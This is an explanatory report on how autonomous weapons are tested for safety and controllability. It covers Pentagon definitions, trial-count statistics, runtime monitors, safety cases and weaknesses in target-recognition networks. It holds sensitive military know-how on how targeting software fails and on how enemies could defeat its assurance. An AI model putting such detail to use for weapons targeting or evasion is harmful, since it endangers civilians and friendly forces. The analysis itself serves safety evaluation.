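# Testing autonomous weapons for safety and control, and the risks of fielding them early

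## Autonomous weapons and who tests them

An autonomous weapon can pick a target and fire at it without further human action once a person has switched it on. The US Navy has had one at sea since 1980, a gun that shoots down missiles closing on a ship. Newer kinds include drones that circle over an area until their software detects something to attack. A soldier with a rifle, or a pilot steering a drone by radio, can catch some errors before they kill anyone. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that without that person, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Before the weapon reaches a unit, those three have to show that it will seldom fire at the wrong thing and that someone can stop it.

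American policy has made testing autonomous weapons a pressing issue. Drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. One small strike drone requires three to six people and a radio link that the enemy can jam, and autonomy could reduce the need for both. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. By July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes as a way to get autonomous and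 robotic equipment to all the forces faster. The command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It still needs legislation, though the memo's two signatories write that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and the mission sentence does not mention testing.

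### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

Many of those drones will have a human pilot and so will not count as autonomous weapons. American officials draw that distinction using the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a further revision within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

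Under the 2023 text, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". It is semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has chosen, decide when to fire and home in on them.

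A specific target group is a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft, not a model of tank. So a missile is semi-autonomous if a crew sends it against four tanks they have seen, and autonomous if they send it to look for any tank of that model, even with the same seeker and code.

The directive also calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" if its operator can step in and break off an engagement. Its glossary classes these weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, but summaries often treat them as a middle category. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), for instance, uses a convenient shorthand that matches semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons to a human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, would drop the loop language. He points out in *Autonomous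 Weapon Systems* that "human in the loop" does not occur in the directive. The standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can meet before launch. US policy does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no agreed definition of these weapons outside the United States.

One dispute over the American definition of an autonomous weapon bears on testing. CSIS researchers argue that officials look for autonomy in the munition, although the choice of target is moving into the software that commands it. For example, a program might merge sensor feeds and assign a target to each of 300 drones, and each drone would only go where it was sent. The researchers want the definition to cover anything that can choose and attack targets by itself, including software that commands munitions. A strict reading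 of the existing text already covers most of this, because the text defines an operator as a person, and a target picked by software was not selected by a person. The change would matter mostly in practice, because someone would have to test the commanding software as a weapon, even if each drone had a good record on its own.

The other dispute is about when an attack still counts as following a person's choice of target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also from July 2026, describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt for single tanks in the area, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected. The directive sets no limit on how old or dispersed a "specific target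 group" may be.

### What the machine decides and what a person decides

Drones that home in on targets by themselves after losing their radio link are nearer the human-controlled end of the scale. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the target groups on their screens. Each drone could then correct its path without a signal, identify and rank targets with its onboard camera software, and detonate on impact. Because people had chosen the groups, this fits the semi-autonomous class. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 were less autonomous. According to Just Security, the operator flew it for most of the flight and gave up control only for the final dive.

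The Phalanx, a Navy ship defence gun in service since 1980, normally fires under a person's direct control. When more missiles or aircraft come in than a person can follow, the operator switches it to automatic, and the system then chooses what to shoot and when. According to Horowitz, the human decisions are the commander's authorisation to defend the ship this way and the operator's decision to switch modes. Land-based air defence batteries such as the American Patriot work similarly in automatic mode. Software classifies the radar tracks and launches interceptors, while the crew decides when to enter that mode and watches for a reason to halt it. Both systems are old, and their task is relatively easy for an autonomous weapon because few harmless objects approach a warship at missile speed. Even so, batteries like the Patriot have shot down friendly aircraft.

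Loitering munitions, which are flying bombs that wait over an area for a target, span most of the range of autonomy. Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars and dives on them. It selects which radar to hit after a person decides where and when to launch it. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly find and track targets and run a whole mission on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack. The Altius is therefore semi-autonomous more because of how it is used than how it is built, and a buyer would learn little about how it behaves without an operator from tests in which one approves every shot.

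Weapons are hardest to classify when the evidence is second-hand. The Turkish Kargu-2 may have hunted retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator, as a 2021 United Nations report described, but its maker disputes that it was autonomous. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia's V2U finds, chooses and strikes targets without an operator. CSIS researchers write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with the V2U coming closest, but a few pages later they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems".

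The US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are designed to fly largely by themselves, but a human pilot in the air with them still oversees any use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that a commander sends into a war zone with authority to attack enemy bombers. The commander would decide on the mission and the type of target, and the aircraft would find the bombers and launch the missiles. His rule of thumb is that the machine is easier to trust on a "cleaner" battlefield. He expects an autonomous tank to be much harder to build and test because of the variety of things it would meet on the ground.

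### Safe, controllable and effective

A hypothetical gun turret guards an air base by shooting down small drones and has an automatic mode like that of the Phalanx.

The turret is safe if its rate of wrongful engagements is low. A wrongful engagement means firing at a person or object the operator did not intend to attack, such as a friendly helicopter or a farmer on a ladder. The directive's term, "unintended engagement", also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The rate is meaningful only for a stated operating envelope: the targets, places, times, weather and enemy countermeasures for which officials approve the weapon. The Department of Defense asks for "acceptable levels" of risk, not zero risk, while the weapon still does its job, and gives no figure for what is acceptable.

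Controllability is a separate property. It means that a person can understand what the turret is doing, limit where, when and at what it fires, and stop it in time. The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", but sets no time limit. The directive does set one in its definition of a supervised weapon, which requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Suppose the turret fires two seconds after it classifies an object, and its operator needs five seconds to recognise a helicopter and press stop (both figures are invented). The helicopter would be lost even though the stop button works. If nobody can recall a missile after launch, people have to control it entirely beforehand, by limiting its area, time and target.

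The memorandum bars companies from keeping the ability to disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, so a maker cannot offer a secret remote switch as the safeguard.

Effectiveness is whether the turret stops hostile drones. A turret that fired at everything in the air would be highly effective but would endanger the base's own pilots. Safety alone is not enough either, because a turret that never fired would be safe. Official evaluations do not always separate effectiveness from safety. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, treats safety as one of several inputs to the judgment of whether a system is effective and suitable. Interpreting a favourable verdict therefore requires the count of wrongful engagements behind it.

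### Two kinds of check, two kinds of test

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. If the turret's specification requires it to hold fire in any sector the operator has closed, engineers close a sector, fly target drones through it and see whether the gun fires.

Validation is checking that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Here the base's own defence troops run the turret at dusk, with birds about and friendly helicopters landing, and the question is whether they can protect the base without endangering it. A turret can pass the first check and fail the second. If nobody thought to write friendly drones into the specification, a turret that shoots them down has met every requirement on paper. This is a live worry: the Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes the requirements for their behaviour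 as often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation data", by which they mean data for tuning a model during training. It has little to do with validation in this sense.)

Tests also differ in who runs them and why. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes developmental testing as work by contractors and the government that gives feedback on a design before production or deployment. For the turret, the maker's engineers might fly a quadcopter along a surveyed path, discover that the tracker loses it against bright cloud, rewrite the code and fly the path again. These tests are meant to find faults, so a run of early failures is no cause for alarm.

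Operational testing comes later. The government runs it in realistic conditions, with ordinary military users, to learn whether the weapon works for them. This testing is meant to be independent of the developer. The Department of Defense manual, for example, requires testers to hold a set of test data that shares no examples with the data used in development, and to keep it from the developers, which prevents them from tuning the software to the test. The set must include erroneous inputs and situations unlike those in the training data.

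### Who does what

The contractor designs the weapon, writes the software and runs the first tests. Its data are indispensable because it knows the system better than anyone, but insufficient because it wants the sale. Government developmental testers run their own trials or review the contractor's results, under policy from the Pentagon's research and engineering office.

Each service has its own organisation for operational tests, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office), which Congress created in 1983, oversees them. It approves the operational test plans of major programmes and judges whether the testing was adequate, but the service commands normally carry out the tests. The office has become smaller. GAO reports that Hegseth told the office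 in May 2025 to drop any function the law does not require and to cut civilian staff, and that in November 2025 he ordered less test oversight across the department.

Lawyers review each weapon for consistency with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. The military services must ensure that these reviews happen, and the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates them. The lawyers depend on the testers because they need to know whether a weapon can tell a tank from a bus before they can judge whether it complies with the law.

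For most weapons, the ordinary chain of acquisition officials then decides whether to field them. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior Pentagon officials. The Department of Defense defines fielding as any step that makes a weapon available for operational use, whatever procurement route it took, so a prototype that goes to a unit for use in combat counts as a fielded weapon.

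From that day, the commander in the theatre is responsible for using the weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. If the air base's commander lends the turret to a port full of gulls and ferries, the turret is outside its operating envelope, in conditions its test results don't cover.

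## Setting a safety requirement and counting the trials to prove it

A commander can tell that a port full of ferries is outside the turret's operating envelope only if someone has written the envelope down. For the air base, it might cover drones under 25 kilograms, within two kilometres of the runway, by day or night, in any weather short of thick fog, while an enemy jams satellite navigation. (All the numbers about the turret are invented.) Each condition adds to the testing. If the envelope includes night, for example, someone has to fly friendly aircraft past the gun at night.

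Designing a statistical test requires knowing how often each condition occurs, which a list of limits leaves out. Gliders and delivery drones may both be inside the envelope, but a glider passes the base once a month and a delivery drone every hour. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes writing the envelope as a probability model and using it to calculate how many test cases are needed for a required accuracy. However, a developer's existing test cases often follow a different distribution. For the turret, radar logs could supply the frequencies of friendly traffic, but not those of future attacks.

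### Listing the hazards

Engineers then list what could go wrong inside the envelope. American programmes do this under *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the Pentagon's system safety standard, whose current edition is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). They grade each hazard by severity, in four categories from catastrophic to negligible. One death is enough to make a hazard catastrophic, so shooting down a friendly helicopter falls in that category. They also grade each hazard by probability, on a scale that runs from frequent through remote and improbable to eliminated.

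Engineers assess software differently from hardware because a new targeting program has no failure history. LDRA, a software-testing company, quotes a passage of the standard on its website which says that software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". Engineers therefore replace probability with one of five categories, based on how much control the software has over the hardware. Category 1 means complete autonomous control. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) explains that more autonomy calls for more effort to assure the software. The control category and the severity together give a criticality index, which sets a minimum list of assurance tasks. The turret in automatic mode would get the most demanding list.

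This is a reasonable way to decide where engineers should focus, but it does not produce a failure rate. A contractor could finish every task and still not know whether the turret will fire at one helicopter in a hundred or one in a million.

Some accidents also happen without anything breaking. Suppose a helicopter pilot switches to a new transponder code at noon and the base sends that code to the turret at one o'clock. At half past twelve the turret shoots the helicopter down, with its radar, software and gun all working as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, teach a method that looks for accidents of this sort by examining commands as well as parts. (STPA stands for System-Theoretic Process Analysis.)

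The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what, from the commander through the operator and the software to the gun. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. Thomas (2019) lists four ways, and the turret's command to fire can go wrong in all of them. The software can withhold the command while a hostile drone closes in, give it when the object is a helicopter, give it too early, before the transponder has answered, or stop the burst too soon, so that a damaged drone glides on into the fuel store. Finally, the analysts list the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command, and the stale transponder code should be among them. Each scenario is a candidate for a test. No method guarantees a complete list, which is one reason to test on ordinary traffic as well.

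### Choosing a tolerable rate

A failure rate needs a denominator. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes measures including failures per hour, for systems that continuously control something dangerous, and probability of failure on demand, for systems that act only when called on. The second suits the turret, where a demand is a friendly or civilian object coming within range and a failure is a wrongful engagement.

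Suppose 40 such objects come within range each day. If the turret has a 1 percent chance of wrongly firing at each, it will do so once every 2.5 days on average, which no air base would accept. At 1 in 10,000, the average is once every 250 days. But 100 of these turrets, at bases with similar traffic, would together average one wrongful engagement every 2.5 days.

A weapon can look safer when its error rate is stated per encounter rather than over its whole life. *MIL-STD-882E* classes hazards by their probability over the life of an item, and its "remote" band runs from one in a million to one in a thousand. An error rate of one in 10,000 per object does not put the turret in that band, because the turret meets 14,600 friendly or civilian objects in a single year. Its chance of at least one wrongful engagement in that year is about 77 percent, so the hazard is "frequent".

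Overall accuracy is an even worse measure. Say the turret encounters 200 harmless objects and one hostile drone every five days. If it never fired, it would be right 99.5 percent of the time. If it hit every hostile drone but also fired at 1 percent of harmless objects, it would fire about three times in five days, twice at harmless objects. If it fired at only 1 in 10,000 harmless objects, about one firing in 50 would be wrong. With the same software, the proportion of wrongful firings would be much lower during a mass raid, because there would be more hostile drones to hit.

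Test records have to count wrongful shots separately from missed drones. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that count a car's failures without separating them by type. Assessors who use such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be conservative.

Since Pentagon policy gives no figure for acceptable risk, each programme has to choose one. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil systems. The advanced technology that protects users from an enemy conflicts with the simple, conservative design that would protect them from faults in their own equipment. Suppose the turret's buyers settle on 1 in 10,000.

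### What a clean test proves

The testers fly friendly aircraft past the turret n times, and it never fires. If its true chance of wrongly firing is p, the chance of one clean pass is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have produced such a run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest p left standing satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

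For large n this is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

300 clean passes show only that the rate of wrongful engagements is below about 1 percent, which still allows one every 2.5 days at this base. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean passes, or four years of flying at 20 passes a day.

| Trials | 95% upper bound, no wrongful engagement | Could still mean one every | 95% upper bound, one wrongful engagement | Could still mean one every |
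|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.5 days | 1.6% | 1.6 days |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 25 days | 0.16% | 16 days |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 250 days | 0.016% | 160 days |

The 95 percent confidence level means that a turret worse than the bound would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that this particular turret is safe also depends on what people had reason to believe about it before the test.

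Short tests let a lot of bad systems through. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that if a language model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, a test of 313 prompts will find no harmful answers 73 percent of the time. Similarly, if the turret's true rate were one wrongful shot in 1,000 passes, ten times the agreed limit, it would get through 300 passes without a wrongful shot 74 percent of the time.

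If the turret fires once at a friendly aircraft, the testers find the largest failure probability p that would give one failure or none at least 5 percent of the time. This is about 4.7/n, so the same requirement now takes about 47,000 trials. The testers have to set the rule for stopping and passing before they start, because a team that keeps adding trials until the turret passes will accept more than the intended 5 percent of bad turrets.

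In practice the contractor will want to repair the fault, which changes the program that the earlier trials tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be another long run without failures.

A zero-failure test also often rejects weapons that meet the requirement. A turret that just meets 1 in 10,000 would fail the 30,000-pass test 95 percent of the time, and one ten times better would still fail about 26 percent of the time. A contractor has to build a turret much safer than required or persuade the buyer to pay for a longer test that permits a few failures.

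### When the arithmetic breaks down

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble what the turret will meet in service, and that the software does not change.

Flying one helicopter past the turret 30,000 times in one sunny month would not be adequate evidence, because a program generally gives the same output for the same input, so repetition adds little. As an extreme case, suppose the turret's mistakes depend entirely on the day's light and weather, and the testers fly 300 passes on each of 100 days. The 30,000 passes then count as only 100 independent trials, and the bound on the error rate is 3 percent instead of 0.01 percent. Real tests fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Salako and Muhammad call independence "only approximate, at best" for a monitor that checks a self-driving car's decisions, because one decision may be linked to the next.

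An unrealistic mix of test cases can distort the result even more. Suppose 5 percent of the harmless traffic is gliders at dusk, and the turret wrongly fires at 2 percent of those and at nothing else. Its overall rate of wrongful engagement is 1 in 1,000, or one every 25 days. A test without gliders at dusk would record no wrongful engagements, however long it ran.

Developers may also have tuned a system to pass its trials, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) takes into account. The easiest way to do this with the turret is to make it fire less often. The trials therefore also need hostile drones, and the testers have to count how many the turret lets through.

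Scoring each pass is also difficult. A range safety officer will cut the power if the barrel swings towards a crewed helicopter, and then nobody sees whether the turret would have fired. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with automatic braking. If the car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may or may not have been necessary. Engineers have to use a model to reconstruct from the logs what would have happened without the intervention, and the model may be wrong.

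Strictly speaking, a software update restarts the count of trials. An enemy can also invalidate the result without touching the software, for example by learning how to make a friendly helicopter look hostile. Running more trials beforehand does not protect against this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes the general point that a stricter test cannot by itself constrain an intervention "that begins after observation ends".

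### Aircraft, reactors and cars

Butler and Finelli (1993) did this calculation for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy of the system could expect to wait 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they could expect to wait 114 years.

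The two NASA researchers then examined some shortcuts, including the common practice of plotting how the failure rate falls as developers fix bugs and extending the line to predict later rates. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. The extended line implied that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

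Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If the versions failed independently and each erred once in a million runs, at least two would err on the same run only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version. A buyer should be wary of a turret whose safety argument multiplies the error rates of two image classifiers, because both may misclassify an odd silhouette in poor light.

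Littlewood and Strigini also give a rule of thumb for an assessor who starts with no opinion about a system. If the system runs for a certain time without failing, it has a 50 percent chance of running that long again without failing. The turret's 300 clean passes correspond to 7.5 days of traffic at the base. On that evidence alone, the chance of a wrongful engagement in the first 7.5 days of automatic operation is about 50 percent.

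These papers considered much stricter targets than the turret's, so they do not show that testing can never prove software safe. Butler and Finelli call testing infeasible only for rates below one failure in 10 million hours. The turret's target of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters works out at one in 6,000 hours, which they would class as moderate reliability. Thirty thousand trials would take a lot of flying, but far less than a million years. However, the turret's target is near the limit of what cautious regulators have accepted. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidance let assessors assume a failure rate no better than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software.

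Standards differ on the use of statistics to assess reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an aviation software standard gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data, because their results can't be trusted. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level.

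The argument reached a wider public with self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 driving around the clock 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20 percent better than human drivers would take the same fleet 11 billion miles and about 500 years. More common events take less driving to test for, and about a month without a reported crash would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human crash rate.

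The software engineer Derek Jones objected to the study's small fleet in a December 2025 mailing-list exchange. The study estimates that its fleet would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, the distance needed to measure the death rate to within 20 percent. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would cover that distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that judging a vehicle already in mass use is a different problem from deciding whether to allow it. That reply applies even more strongly to weapons. A hundred turrets would meet 30,000 harmless objects in 7.5 days, but if their guns were loaded, the people near those bases would be the test subjects. Jones would have a good point if the guns were unloaded and the turrets only recorded what they would have fired at, although one week is too short to sample the weather well.

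### Starting from prior evidence

Counting trials from zero leaves out what engineers knew before the test. Bayesian methods start with a probability that the turret is safe and update it with the test results. But if the test produces no failures, the updated probability depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reduce how much the assessor has to assume. The assessor mainly has to state how confident they are that the system meets its design goal, which is stricter than the requirement. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic beliefs compatible with that confidence. For cars designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers, 90 percent prior confidence reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10 percent increases them to 476 million.

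If the turret's design goal is 1 in 100,000, the same formula gives about 57,000 clean trials for an assessor with 10 percent prior confidence, about 33,000 at 50 percent, and about 8,300 at 90 percent. The figure at 50 percent is slightly higher than plain counting gives. At 95 percent, no trials are needed, because the assessor already believes what the test was supposed to show.

The dispute is then over how to justify the 90 percent. A company might cite its record. Littlewood and Strigini say that if a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses and nothing else is known, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a company needs eight successful weapons in a row, all similar to the turret, to justify 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising basis for the figure, a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional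 means.

Under this method, a failure during testing greatly increases the number of miles needed. In one example, the claim is a rate of about four deaths per billion miles, and the cars have already had one death. The assessor with 90 percent prior confidence then needs 3.9 billion miles, 16 times the classical figure. The pessimistic calculation allows for the possibility that a car meeting its goal would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it.

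Safety evidence from one place also counts for less when a system moves to another. Suppose the cars have driven their 69 million clean miles in one city, and the company is 99 percent sure that a second city is no more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it still needs about 19 million clean miles in the second city. If it is only 80 percent sure, it needs 170 million, far more than the first city took. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) also finds a limit to how much old evidence can help. In one example with 200 clean trials in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raised confidence from 84 to 90 percent, and the gains were levelling off. A turret's trials at a desert base therefore provide some evidence about its safety at a coastal one, but more desert trials alone will not be enough to prove it safe there.

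Strigini, who worked on both the 1993 and the 2020 calculations, still wrote in 2025 that "strong claims remain hard to prove".

### Searching for failures

Random sampling also wastes trials, because most of the 40 objects a day are easy and testers would learn more from gliders, odd silhouettes and bad light. Importance sampling lets them concentrate on dangerous cases and then weight the results by how rare those cases are. Suppose engineers know that all the turret's wrongful engagements come from the hardest 1 percent of encounters. To show that the overall rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need only show a rate below 1 percent among the hard encounters, which takes 300 trials without a wrongful engagement instead of 30,000.

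This method works only if the engineers are right that hard encounters make up 1 percent of the total and that the other 99 percent are harmless. Showing by random testing that those are harmless would again take about 30,000 trials. Salako and Muhammad note that methods like this typically need detailed data or a validated model. A bridge builder can find the worst load and test beyond it, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that software seldom allows a comparable test, because it fails more from unexpected combinations of events than from too much of one thing. They consider stress testing useful for debugging but a poor way to measure reliability.

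A search is a very good debugging aid, however, and a failure it finds is easy to interpret. One repeatable case of the turret firing at a helicopter inside its operating envelope is reason enough to delay fielding the turret. When a search finds nothing, a buyer has to ask how good the searchers were and how long they had.

Faster trials would help too. Butler and Finelli concede that testing becomes feasible if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run it much faster than real time. In their example, the million years of testing falls to 1.3 years if the system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. The turret meets 40 harmless objects a day, so a simulator might run 30,000 encounters quickly, provided they are realistic enough to count and someone can check whether the turret responded correctly.

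### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with the evidence for each step. For the turret, the top claim might be that it wrongly engages no more than 1 in 10,000 harmless objects inside its envelope. Claims about the classifier, the transponder check and the operator's training would support it, each with its own evidence. Salako and Muhammad mention two frameworks, the UL 4600 standard and a method called Assurance 2.0. Under Assurance 2.0, the argument should explicitly state "defeaters", which are doubts that would undermine a claim if true.

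*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) works through a small example, a safety argument for software that detects cones. In tests the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The method converts those counts into 95.6 percent belief in the performance claim, 4.3 percent disbelief and 0.08 percent uncertainty. The uncertainty is tiny because the sample is large, but it does not reflect the quality of the data, so the researchers add more uncertainty for that. This is sensible, but the amount they add is a judgment, and it could easily matter more than the 2,440 test results.

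A designer can make the safety argument easier to support by adding a runtime monitor, a simple and separately checked program that can override the complex program doing the work. With this arrangement, described in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, an assessor can take the chance of a dangerous failure to be at most the complex program's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor has any fault at all. If 300 clean trials put the failure rate of the turret's classifier below 1 percent, and engineers can justify 99 percent confidence that the monitor is faultless, the chance of a dangerous failure is at most about 1 in 10,000. Showing this by trials alone would take about 30,000 flights.

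"Faultless" here means that the monitor does everything in its specification. If the specification is to block fire at anything with a friendly transponder, the monitor does not protect a glider without one, and the only figure available for such gliders is the classifier's 1 percent.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that combining a developer's good record with a long failure-free test would justify much more confidence than either alone. They were considering failure rates around one in a billion, and for a turret that needs 1 in 10,000, a modest gain might be enough. A reviewer of the turret's safety case should start with the 99 percent figure for the monitor, because that figure did not come from test flights past the gun.

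## Why target recognition and decision software is hard to validate

The turret's classifier, the program that tells a drone from a helicopter, learned its rule from labelled images. Its engineers showed a neural network thousands of them and adjusted the numbers inside it until its answers matched the labels. Nobody can read those numbers and say which features the network relies on, so a reviewer can't check the rule line by line, as they could with ordinary code, and has to infer it from the network's answers in tests. Three hundred correct answers on sunny days are consistent with many different rules, some of which fail in fog.

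The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre that advises the Pentagon, published a roadmap for assuring autonomous systems in 2020. The National Academies reported to the Air Force in 2023 on the difficulty of testing systems that use AI. More recent papers quantify several of the problems.

### No complete specification of a legitimate target

The law of war lets soldiers attack an enemy fighter, but not one who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A civilian truck can become a target when it carries ammunition. These distinctions depend on what people are doing and why, which no camera measures. A quadcopter flying over the air base's fence may be scouting for an attack, or it may belong to a teenager who has lost control of it. Engineers therefore cannot define "fire only at legitimate targets" in terms of sensor data, and verification requires a written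 specification to check the software against.

Developers test target recognition software against the labels in their data, as a substitute for testing whether it can identify threats. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available object detectors on 3,316 video frames from a military site in France and a test facility in Norway. The civilian data used for retraining had no tanks, so the researchers merged tanks, cars and vans into one "vehicle" class. A detector therefore got the same credit for finding a car as for finding a T-72 tank. The researchers accept that a person would have to judge whether each vehicle was a threat, and they did not intend the detectors for operational use. Their scoring also penalised boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, though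 they doubt this would matter to a user who wants to know that the tank is there. They call it an open question what "reasonable performance" means for a military detector.

The best remedy is to give the machine a narrower task that testers can score. The turret's specification could define its targets as small flying objects in a sector the operator has closed to friendly traffic. Sensors can estimate size, and the commander who closes the sector takes responsibility for treating every small flying object inside it as hostile. For harder cases, several officers can label the same images separately. Where they disagree, testers have no right answer to score against, so those cases belong outside the operating envelope.

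*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a defence bill the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. After a wrongful engagement, investigators could use these records to see whether the software misread the object or whether the narrower question it was built to answer was the wrong one.

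### Changes of scene, angle, sensor and camouflage

A network learns whatever features separate the classes in its training images, and these may not be features of the object itself. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1 percent of test images. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and retrained the network. It was still correct 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When the images kept the vehicle but lost most of its surroundings, accuracy was 98.5 percent, so the network does not need the ground to score well, but a high score on this test does not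 prove that a network relies on the vehicle.

Moving to new places reduces accuracy much more. Shaya used a newer set of radar images, covering 40 civilian vehicles, and trained the network on two simple scenes. It scored 96.8 percent on new images from those scenes and 22.8 percent at a factory, in a city and in woodland. Hiding most of the background in both training and testing raised the second figure to 30.8 percent, recovering only 8 of the 74 points lost. The background had caused some of the errors, but a buyer should not expect cropping the images to solve the problem. Starting from a network that had already learned from about 180,000 radar images did not help either. That network relied on the background even more, although its ordinary test scores were about the same.

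Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those in the training data. With the amount of training data fixed, accuracy averaged 57 percent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

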